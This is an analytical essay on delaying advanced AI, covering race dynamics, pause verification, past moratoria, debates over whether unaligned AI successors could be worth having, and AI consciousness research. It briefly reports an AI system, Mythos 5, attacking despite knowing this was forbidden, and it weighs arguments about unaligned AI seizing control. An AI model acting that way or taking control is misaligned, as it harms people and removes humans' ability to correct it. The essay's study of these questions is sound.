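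Suppose a future led by your country is worth 1, one led by the rival is worth 0.5, and extinction is worth 0. If neither side rushes, the future is worth 0.75, the average of the first two. If both rush, each has an even chance of being first. The expected values for your country are then as follows.

| | Rival slows down | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Your country slows down | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Your country rushes | 0.50 | 0.35 |

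A country does best by doing whatever its rival does. It should slow down if it thinks there is at least a 46 percent chance that the rival will too. Carlsmith warns that leaders who assume the other side will rush can cause it to rush.

Whether the game is a stag hunt depends on how each side values a future led by the other. If a side values that future at less than about a ninth of one it leads itself, rushing is better for it even when the rival slows down, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. A government that thinks losing to its rival is nearly as bad as extinction will be hard to persuade to slow down. A government that doesn't believe in the danger will also be hard to persuade, because its estimates for the first column would be quite different. Carlsmith acknowledges both problems.

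Lifland wants to test whether China would cooperate. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, but as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause as both infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. With a lead of several months, the United States could probably pause briefly without letting China win, so Amodei's objection is stronger against a long pause than against Lifland's initial one.

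An agreement would also have to be verifiable. Governments can monitor chips fairly well, because only a few companies make the most advanced ones and data centres are large and use a lot of power. They can't easily monitor people working on better algorithms. Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. The later *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts the improvement at sixfold a year, which would cut these times to about 15 months and two and a half years. A pause would probably slow the search for better algorithms, so catching up would take longer than these rates imply.

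The history of arms control gives some reason to worry. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after signing the treaty that banned such weapons, because the treaty had no effective means of verification. Enforcing a strict ban on algorithmic research would require inspectors to watch what researchers think and write, and Carlsmith finds that surveillance frightening in itself.

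He also thinks a pause by agreement would be hard to end. To prove that its next system is safe, a country would have to show its methods to an international body, and some of that body's staff would come from the rival or might secretly work for it. Any secret project abroad would then benefit from the disclosure. Domestic regulators have less of this problem, since they can keep one company's secrets from another. Carlsmith's best guess is that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of holding back dangerous AI for a few years, and perhaps for much longer, but that pauses lasting decades face much more serious obstacles.

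### What changes during the wait

Even if alignment research makes good progress, a pause can leave the world worse off by changing who builds the system. Amodei recalls that when he entered the field, he thought the danger depended on the choices of the people building AI, and he disagreed with those who pictured it as a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, it matters a great deal who builds it. Suppose that without a pause, a careful company is certain to finish first and would run a 20 percent risk of disaster, while a careless one would run a 60 percent risk. If a pause halves both risks but gives the careless company some chance of finishing first, it still reduces the overall risk as long as that chance is below 50 percent.

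Bostrom lists several ways a pause could favour the careless. Work might move underground or to less cooperative states. If the rules exempted national security, work would move from civilian companies to the armed forces. There, the public would know less about it, developers would put more effort into destructive uses, and the alignment work might be less competent. A successful military project could also help a small group seize power. Bostrom adds that the campaign for a pause might convince governments that AI is strategically vital and make them compete harder.

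Other dangers can grow during a delay, because people would still have today's AI systems. The timing formula for civilisation assumed a constant background risk of 0.1 percent a year. Suppose the risk from AI starts at 50 percent and falls by a twentieth each year. With the constant background risk, the best wait is about 64 years, and the risk at launch is about 2 percent. If the biological weapons that worry Carlsmith double the background risk every five years, the best wait falls to about 18 years, and the risk at launch rises to about 20 percent. Both results assume that a successful launch would end the other dangers.

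Better hardware puts dangerous systems within reach of more people. Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, notes that the price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. A ban that made chips eleven times as expensive would therefore lose its effect in seven to ten years. This estimate assumes that the ban doesn't slow chip improvement, though it probably would. Better algorithms also reduce the cost of training, and much faster. If chips and algorithms both kept their recent pace, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in about two years, or in three and a half if algorithms improved at half that pace.

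An agreement becomes harder to keep as the number of possible developers grows. Suppose each party able to build the most capable AI has a 2 percent chance of breaking the agreement in any year. The agreement then has a 55 percent chance of lasting ten years with three such parties, and about a one in 400 chance with thirty. Barnett doubts that governments could maintain an indefinite pause for more than a few decades without a worldwide police state. He compares the problem with tax havens, which have survived repeated attempts to abolish them because each small country gains by being a tax haven. He worries that the habits of such a police state would outlast the pause, as the habits of communist rule still show in how eastern Germany votes.

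During a delay, governments could set up bodies like those that certify aircraft. The United States' aviation regulator decides whether a plane may fly but doesn't build planes itself, which is why Carlsmith worries less about domestic regulators becoming too powerful. Engineers could build chips that report where they are and what they are doing, which would make the next agreement easier to check. Carlsmith also hopes that AI systems weaker than superintelligence will reduce other dangers, for example by helping to defend against disease. In Bostrom's model, if people now alive became confident that medicine would soon cut death rates from ageing by 90 percent, a fifty-year delay would harm them less than a ten-year delay would now.

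Chips get cheaper even if governments do nothing, but better institutions and defences take deliberate effort. If governments only pause AI, the world will probably end up in a worse position to take the gamble, except for whatever alignment researchers have learned.

### How earlier moratoria ended

Barnett divides past moratoria into those that governments or scientists soon lifted and those that became lasting bans. His first group includes the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, in which biologists join genes from different organisms, and the 2014 moratorium on American funding for gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. His second includes the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests and the bans on human cloning and on editing genes that children inherit (germline editing).

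The recombinant DNA moratorium is the most encouraging example for advocates of a pause. The scientists who had called for it met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for more dangerous experiments. The pause lasted under a year and produced a safety system that governments then adopted. But the scientists already knew roughly which precautions to take, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them, and nobody has an equivalent for superintelligence.

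The gain-of-function pause lasted three years, until December 2017, when the American government began to review risky proposals one at a time. The government suspended funding for the most dangerous work again in May 2025. Governments can therefore restart a technology and stop it again, though this would not help once a superintelligence had escaped control.

The history of nuclear testing fits Barnett's second group less well than he suggests. The Soviet Union broke the 1958 moratorium in 1961, and the United States soon resumed testing. In 1963 the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They kept testing underground, and France and China, which hadn't signed, continued in the atmosphere. The treaty lasted partly because it left the weapons programmes a way to continue.

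The ban on germline editing survived a violation. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and other scientists did not follow him. The twins' birth did not change the world for everyone else, but one successful violation of a ban on superintelligence might. A ban on AI therefore has to work far better than the one on germline editing to achieve the same delay.

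Demand for the technology seems to explain much of the difference. Recombinant DNA promised new medicines and a new industry, and researchers wanted to get back to it. Few people lose money from the absence of human cloning. By that standard, AI is much more like recombinant DNA, and a pause is more likely to end early or break down than to last forever. Nuclear power is the main counterexample. Germany suspended its older reactors for three months after the 2011 Fukushima accident, then decided to close all its reactors. In the United States, nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 1990, although building plants is legal. But electricity companies could burn coal and gas instead, whereas no other technology offers what superintelligence might.

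### A pause that doesn't end

Barnett put the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10 and 50 percent. He thinks governments would extend a temporary pause by default because no one can prove that an AI isn't hiding its intentions, and he doubts that companies could supply such proof within decades. The longer the pause lasts, the larger the possible jump in capability when it ends, which gives a nervous government another reason to extend it. People who want to protect their jobs might also push to keep the pause going.

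Bostrom adds that a government could keep postponing a launch for psychological reasons, like someone who has resolved to swim but stands at the edge of cold water and keeps deciding to go in a minute later. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but one dominant country or an international body with wide discretion over the date might postpone the launch indefinitely. A strictly enforced global ban has the greatest risk of becoming permanent, since nobody anywhere could continue development.

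Katja Grace of AI Impacts disagrees, arguing in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that a pause is unlikely to last for an extremely long time. She compares the worry to that of a person on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they never get warm again. She argues that people won't forget about superintelligence if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She thinks people who fear a permanent pause trust themselves to decide well but assume that later generations won't.

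Barnett and Grace are partly talking about different things. Barnett's 10 to 50 percent is for restrictions that hold back advanced AI for more than ten years and have no fixed end, but these need not be permanent. If a pause has a 10 percent chance of ending each year, 35 percent of such pauses last more than ten years, which is within Barnett's range, but only one in 200 lasts more than fifty. Grace's answer is therefore convincing about centuries but much less so about decades. Grace's answer would be weaker if bans became harder to lift the longer they lasted, as the American experience with nuclear power suggests, or if wolajacy is right that investors would be hard to win back.

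How much this matters depends on the value of a world that never builds superintelligence. Suppose launching now carries a 20 percent risk, and a pause would cut this to 10 percent but might become permanent. If a world without superintelligence is worth half as much as a successful launch, then, ignoring background risk, the pause is worthwhile as long as its chance of becoming permanent is below 25 percent. If that world is worth nothing, the limit is 11 percent. Anyone who agrees with Grace would accept the pause on either assumption.

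On the person-affecting view, a thirty-year pause is nearly as bad as a permanent one, because at Bostrom's death rate more than half of the people now alive would die before it ended. Grace's argument does little to reassure people who hold this view, and Barnett's figure is more relevant to them. They would want any agreement to state in advance what would end the pause and to set a standard that researchers could meet. Carlsmith's approach comes closer to this than a demand for proof does. It sets a separate standard for each level of capability, which governments could relax if secret projects were catching up.

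## Whether waiting would tell us which successors are worth having

Even if governments hold a pause for as long as researchers need and the AI that follows is aligned, the future it creates could be worth very little, because it might obediently spend a galaxy's resources on whatever its owners happened to want. An AI that disobeyed its owners and took over might build a civilisation of conscious beings whose lives go well.

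Let a be the probability that a successor is aligned, Vₐ the average value of the futures that aligned successors would bring about, and Vᵤ the average for unaligned ones. Successor quality is then

Q = a × Vₐ + (1 − a) × Vᵤ

If a delay raises a by Δa, it raises Q by Δa(Vₐ − Vᵤ). The impersonal timing formula implicitly sets Vᵤ to zero. The table shows how much this choice matters when a delay raises the chance of alignment from 50 to 90 percent.

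| Value of an aligned successor's future | Value of an unaligned successor's future | Quality if built now | Quality after the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.925 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

Both futures could be worth 0.1 if, for example, a company builds an AI to run the world's industry and the cheapest suitable design for AI workers has no experiences. If the AI is aligned, people get everything they order, and these workers do nearly all the work. If it is unaligned, it seizes the industry for its own purposes and uses the same workers. Either way, the future consists almost entirely of machines that feel nothing, spread over millions of stars. The delay has made it much more likely that a few billion people keep their lives and property, which matters enormously to them, but it has hardly changed how much value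 the galaxies contain.

### Good successors that nobody aligned

Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, asked in a 2018 essay which unaligned AIs people should be happy to see take over. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 90 percent chance of an aligned AI. On a scale where extinction is 0 and an aligned AI is 1, a good successor has to score above 0.9.

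Christiano separates an AI that wants good things from an AI that people can wrong, which *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a commentary written partly with GPT-4, describes as the difference between an AI with desirable preferences and one that can suffer. He thinks the long-run future depends mostly on an AI's preferences, and he worries that compassionate people will confuse having good preferences with being able to suffer. Someone who argues that we should care about an AI's welfare can easily end up arguing that we should welcome whatever it decides to do, even though most people care about the welfare of dogs and toddlers without thinking they should make decisions for everyone else.

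Many people think of AIs as humanity's children and expect them to spread through space making strange art of their own. Christiano finds it just as realistic to compare them to companies, and to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and maximising something like profit. He argues that nobody has shown this would be good, though he doesn't claim it would be worthless.

He also rejects the opposite view, that no unaligned AI could be a good successor. In his main example, which is deliberately far-fetched, people simulate the Earth until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, then hand the real world to it. If every civilisation in the universe did this, they would in effect swap homes, and none would have to run a 10 percent risk of extinction. Selfish civilisations could keep their own world and take another, so people would first test whether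 the simulated one would hand over control in its turn. According to the commentary, a simulated civilisation could fake its niceness, and its members might suffer. Predicting how an alien society would behave once it had power may also be about as hard as aligning an AI.

Christiano guessed that unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms would recover 25 percent of the value lost by failing at alignment, though he called this guess very uncertain. He thought more reflection could lower the figure to zero or raise it above 90 percent. A delay that prevents misalignment is worth three quarters of what the timing formula implies if the figure is 25 percent, as in the second row of the table, and a tenth if it is 90 percent.

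A delay could help people avoid two mistakes. They might hand the world to an AI that only seems worth caring about, or they might gamble on aligning an AI when they could have built a good successor more safely. Avoiding either mistake takes research on what makes a successor good, and Christiano thought people had done very little of it, even compared with the small amount of work on alignment. A delay without that research could make the first mistake more likely. Companies can train AIs to be sympathetic, and the longer people live with such systems, the more monstrous it may seem to doubt that they are worth caring about.

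Research on which successors are worth having also gets less feedback than alignment research, because nobody can observe how a civilisation turns out after a million years and then try a different one.

Christiano would prefer an aligned AI even if people knew how to build an unaligned one that was probably a good successor, because an aligned AI would let people keep thinking before they did anything irreversible. If alignment works, people can therefore decide after launch which minds should inherit the universe. They need an answer before launch only in case alignment fails, which is why Christiano calls the search for a good successor a plausible plan B.

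### Barnett's symmetry argument

Barnett, who doubted that governments could sustain an indefinite pause, also thinks the usual argument for delay depends on an assumption its supporters rarely state, that an AI civilisation would be worth less than a human one. They begin with astronomical waste, an argument Barnett accepts for an asteroid, which would leave nothing behind. But an AI that wiped out humanity would probably build its own civilisation, so the loss to the universe would be the difference in value between a human future and an AI one.

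A strict utilitarian counts everyone's welfare equally, whatever they are made of, and so can't assume that the human future is better. According to Barnett, nobody has good evidence about what advanced AIs will value, and they might create more welfare than humans would. Delay mainly makes it more likely that AIs will serve human interests. He argues that if nobody can tell whether that would raise or lower total welfare, there is no more reason to slow AI down than to speed it up. People who still favour delay must do so because they care about the survival of the human species for its own sake, or about preserving the values people hold now. Those are legitimate reasons, but they aren't available to a strict utilitarian.

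Barnett says AI killing everyone would be a disaster for people now alive, but he thinks delay also causes many deaths by postponing medical advances. He believes speed is probably the better choice for them if the risk of extinction is below about 15 percent. Bostrom's timing formula gives the same answer at a 15 percent risk, unless safety research removes more than about 13 percent of the remaining risk each year.

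Barnett defends the claim of ignorance at more length in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a worm that lived more than 500 million years ago, so consciousness may arise readily in complex minds. An AI could have odd goals and still enjoy achieving them. He sees no great moral difference between a person's desire for a luxury watch and an AI's desire for another paperclip, if satisfying either makes a conscious being happy.

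He also doubts that people would use aligned AI to fill the universe with happy lives. Few people are total utilitarians, and many would rather keep a forest than replace it with data centres full of happy digital minds. He suggests that people most often create other conscious beings to use them, as they do when they raise animals for meat. He expects owners of aligned AI to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. Whether the AIs that serve them are conscious would depend on which design does the work most cheaply, as it would if an unaligned AI were in charge, so the example of the two industrial futures could come true.

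### Replies to the symmetry argument

People know from their own lives that a human civilisation contains love, curiosity and beauty, and that children inherit much of what their parents care about through genes and upbringing. They have no comparable reason to think an AI would care about any of these things. Barnett replies that developers train AIs largely on human writing, so AIs should pick up human ideas of what is valuable.

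The replay of the July incident counts against him here, because Mythos 5 attacked even though it could say, when asked, that this was out of bounds. An AI can evidently learn human moral concepts without being reliably moved by them. (People also fail to act on their principles, but a civilisation run by people has at least produced a great many lives worth living.)

One critic replying to Barnett in the comments on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* expects people who reflect carefully to become more altruistic, and doesn't expect most future beings to exist because of economic production. Altruists would need only a small share of wealth. If one owner in a hundred used their resources to create happy lives while the rest wasted theirs, the future would contain vastly more happy lives than if nobody did. The critic admits that his points don't make a clear and strong case against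 unaligned AI. But Barnett's argument requires the two futures to be about equally good on average, and a lack of clear evidence doesn't show that they are.

In the earlier example, ten years of waiting cuts the risk of misalignment from 20 to 10 percent, and the background risk is 0.1 percent a year. If an unaligned successor's future is worth a fraction k of an aligned one's, building now is worth 0.8 + 0.2k and waiting is worth 0.99 × (0.9 + 0.1k). Waiting is therefore better whenever k is below about 0.90. For someone who thinks an unaligned successor is equally likely to be worthless or as good as an aligned one, the average k is 0.5, so waiting is better.

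For k to average 1, the possible gains from unaligned AIs doing better than humans must balance the possible losses from their doing worse. This is impossible if people with aligned AI would achieve nearly the best possible future, since nothing could do much better. It is more plausible if they would fall far short, a possibility that *Better Futures*, a series from the Oxford research group Forethought, takes seriously. If humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving the century but would then achieve only a tenth of the best future, the value lost through failing to flourish is 36 times the value lost through failing to survive (0.72 against 0.02). This pessimism gives people more reason to worry about what aligned AI will be used for, but it isn't by itself a reason to think that an AI nobody chose would do better.

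Barnett also objects to basing a huge policy on odds of 51 to 49, because the next argument could reverse such a small edge. This is a reasonable rule for policies that are expensive and hard to undo, but an unaligned AI taking over the world would be even harder to undo. People who keep control can later hand it to AIs if they come to think that AI lives are as good as Barnett suspects, whereas an AI that had seized control would be unlikely to give it back. Barnett's best answer is that human control may not preserve the choice either, since governments could use a pause to entrench the values of whoever was in charge.

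The possibility that a successor would have no experiences strengthens the case against gambling on one. If only conscious beings matter, a civilisation of unconscious machines is worth nothing, however much it builds. Barnett can avoid this conclusion by holding that satisfied preferences matter even if nobody feels the satisfaction. Many people who find utilitarianism attractive would reject that view, because it is hard to say why a preference nobody experiences should count for more than a thermostat's setting. Surviving humans might also fill the galaxies with unconscious servants, but they would at least be conscious themselves and could change their minds.

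Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, relies less on symmetry. He justifies speed by the benefits he expects for billions of people now alive, such as faster medical progress, and says that almost nobody asks about the next billion years when discussing anything but AI. He points out that nobody would accept a devastating war because of a calculation that it would do more good than harm over a billion years. People are right to distrust such calculations when a decision's effects fade, as those of housing regulations do, or mix with the effects of thousands of other decisions. A successor that kept control for good would be unusual because the distant effects would follow from the decision itself, so uncertainty about the far future is a weaker reason to ignore them.

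### Would time settle which AIs are conscious?

A delay would be very useful if an unaligned successor's value depends on its having experiences and the extra time let scientists find out which machines have them. The main method so far is to make a checklist. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues derived 14 "indicator properties" from several leading theories of human consciousness. According to global workspace theory, for example, a mind is conscious of something when specialised parts of the brain broadcast it to all the others through a shared workspace of limited capacity. An AI with such a workspace would have one of the indicators. The researchers examined language models, a program controlling a simulated rat's body and several other systems. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among them, but also no obvious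 technical obstacle to building systems with more of the indicators.

The same group refined the method in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), so that an indicator raises or lowers the probability that a system is conscious in proportion to one's confidence in the theory behind it. In early 2026 the research group Rethink Priorities published a related model that combines many theories and weighs the evidence for each. Its results counted against consciousness in the language models of 2024, but much less strongly than they did for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

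These assessments let people improve their estimates as AI changes only if the right computations are enough for consciousness, whatever hardware performs them. Butlin, Long and colleagues adopt this as a working hypothesis. According to integrated information theory, one of the best-known rival views, consciousness depends on a system's physical structure, and an ordinary computer has almost none even if it perfectly simulates a human brain. If that theory is right, a successor running on today's kind of chips could pass every item on the checklist and still have almost no consciousness.

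Scientists have tried to choose between the theories by experiment. The Cogitate collaboration got supporters of global workspace theory and integrated information theory to agree on their predictions in advance, and published its results in *Nature* in 2025. The team recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, letters and other images for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. If the workspace theory is right, the front of the brain should show a burst of activity when an image appears and another when it vanishes. If integrated information theory is right, areas at the back should stay active and synchronised for as long as the person sees the image.

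The results contradicted parts of both theories. Activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the image, but the team did not find the predicted sustained synchronisation there. The front of the brain represented some features of the images, but mostly lacked the predicted second burst of activity when they vanished. Supporters of both theories kept their positions. Researchers also disagree about which theories are worth testing. In 2023, more than a hundred signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience.

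Experiments like this help because a theory can lose credibility when its predictions fail. Several decades of them might eliminate most present theories. But the subjects are human, and researchers can mostly trust people's reports of what they see. Two theories can fit every human experiment and still imply different answers about whether a machine has feelings. Asking the machine doesn't settle the question, because a system trained on human writing will describe feelings fluently whether or not it has any.

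In *AI and Consciousness* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel expects that companies will soon build systems that are conscious according to some mainstream theories but not others, and that nobody will know which theories are right. He finds none of the standard arguments for or against AI consciousness convincing. If he is right, we probably still wouldn't know whether such systems are conscious after a ten-year delay, and we might not know after several decades.

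He could be too pessimistic. People might learn to train AIs without any human writing about inner life, and see whether they raise the topic on their own. Very capable AIs might also find a better theory of inner life than any human has. But nobody could check that theory directly against an AI's experience, and people would have to trust the judgement of an AI that might have a stake in the answer.

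### A ban justified by ignorance

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, thinks this ignorance is a reason to wait. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), he proposed a worldwide ban until 2050 on all research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He worries that once someone had built a system that could suffer, others could copy it in enormous numbers and might not realise this. People don't yet understand suffering well enough to tell which designs would produce it.

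Governments might lift the ban before 2050 or extend it, because Metzinger wants researchers to replace it gradually with more precise rules as they learn. This makes his proposal one of the few pauses meant to answer a moral question. Unlike a pause on dangerous AI, it would allow a superintelligence that certainly had no experiences but ban a small, harmless system that might suffer.

Nobody agrees on which research "knowingly risks" consciousness. Someone who accepts global workspace theory might apply the ban to much of the AI industry, while someone who accepts integrated information theory could exempt every system that runs on ordinary chips. If governments chose the wider reading and the ban covered all advanced AI, about 45 percent of the people now alive would die before 2050 at the death rate Bostrom uses. Civilisation would also have about a 2.4 percent chance of ending in that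 time, assuming a background risk of 0.1 percent a year. If Schwitzgebel is right, the original reason for the ban would be unchanged in 2050.

The proposal still appeals to anyone who thinks artificial suffering could be vast. A future full of suffering has negative value, so avoiding it is worth more than replacing a worthless future with a mediocre one. Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza have suggested a narrower rule, that developers avoid building systems whose moral status is unclear. With current methods, a company could follow this rule only by building systems much less advanced than the disputed ones, and commercial pressure encourages more advanced systems.

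Bradley and Saad (2025) point out in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that alignment research and fair treatment can conflict. They argue that if people create AIs that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to keep those AIs from threatening humanity without mistreating them. AISI's replay of the July incident wronged nobody if the models feel nothing, but doing the same to a conscious being would mean repeatedly deceiving it and altering its mind without consent. If the models are conscious, a delay spent on such research could produce a safer successor while wronging many of them.

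### Would time improve the people choosing?

Some people hope a delay would make humanity wiser. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), proposes that humanity first reduce its existential risks to a low and stable level and then spend a long time, perhaps centuries, on a "long reflection" about what kind of future is best. William MacAskill defends a similar idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). The argument is that if the rulers of ancient Rome had been able to fix their values for all time, slavery would still exist, and that people today are probably wrong about something as serious. With most of the accessible universe at stake, a few centuries spent thinking would be a small loss.

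Moral improvement on this scale usually takes decades. British campaigners founded their committee against the slave trade in 1787. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and slavery in most of the empire in 1833, 46 years after the campaign began. At that pace, the delay of a year or two that Amodei hopes for would change almost nobody's mind about which successors are worth having, though a delay of fifty years might.

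But the long reflection doesn't require anyone to delay AI. It requires people to put off the irreversible decision about how to use the universe. Ord places the reflection after humanity has made itself safe, and aligned AI could help with both the safety and the thinking. Delaying AI gives people more time to reflect only if the first powerful AI would make somebody's values permanent as soon as it arrived, or would take control before anyone had thought enough. Both are possible, and a few companies now make most of the decisions about what values to give AI.

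*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities because of them, once those AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this would be much better than locking in people's current values. The testing would be difficult because an AI that can change its values after a good argument might also change them after a bad one, as the biased reasoning of some Claude models suggests. Researchers would need time to learn to tell moral insight from rationalisation, so the proposal itself gives a reason for delay.

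Reflection also helps only if it leads people towards what is actually good. Forethought doubts that it would, even with AI to help, because people who start from different values and reflect in different ways could end up further apart, and many might understand what is best and still not want to pursue it. It puts more hope in trade, in which people who care about different things each get most of what they want. But somebody could extract concessions by threatening to create things that others find terrible. If Forethought is right, people would do more good by using a delay to set up fair bargaining than by using it to look for agreement.

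The economist Robin Hanson is far more hostile to the idea. He objects that only a very strong world government could make everyone hold back for so long, and that such a government might stifle the change that reflection needs. He has also argued that human values are drifting in a bad direction. In the past many small cultures competed, and those with harmful habits tended to die out. Now a few large cultures change quickly and face little competition, so habits that would once have destroyed a culture can spread everywhere. Hanson's main example is falling birth rates, which are already too low to maintain the population in more than half of the world's countries.

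A culture with low birth rates may shrink, but that isn't evidence that its values are worse. Hanson's standard is whether a culture can survive, and a humane society could fail it while a cruel one passed. The optimistic view also has a problem, because each generation judges past changes by the values those changes gave it and so tends to see them as progress. The case for calling abolition progress is stronger than most, because the people it freed had been demanding it all along.

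Drift would have to be severe to outweigh a successful delay. In the ten-year example, the future that people would choose would have to lose about a tenth of its value to cancel the gain, even if unaligned futures were worth nothing. For the 64-year wait that the impersonal view favours at 5 percent progress, it would have to lose about 46 percent. Nobody can measure such a loss, but anyone who thinks it likely should also worry about a world without AI.

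Hanson and Barnett also argue that each generation replaces the last anyway. Everyone now alive will die, and future people will hold values that would shock us, as ours would have shocked our ancestors. Hanson thinks much of the fear of AI is a fear of this kind of change. Barnett asks whether being replaced by AIs would be much worse than being replaced by our descendants, since the particular values of people now living are lost either way.

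Comparing AI successors to human descendants leaves out how one generation normally replaces another. Parents raise their children, argue with them and live alongside them for decades, and most of what they value survives in some form. An AI takeover could happen in a year, against the wishes of nearly everyone. The comparison would be fairer if AIs arrived gradually, with human consent, and cared about much of what we care about, but such AIs would be close to aligned.

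The argument is stronger against long delays. After a 64-year wait, most of the people choosing would be today's children or people not yet born. Anyone who wants to wait that long so that humanity can choose its successor wisely has to trust those people's judgement more than their own.
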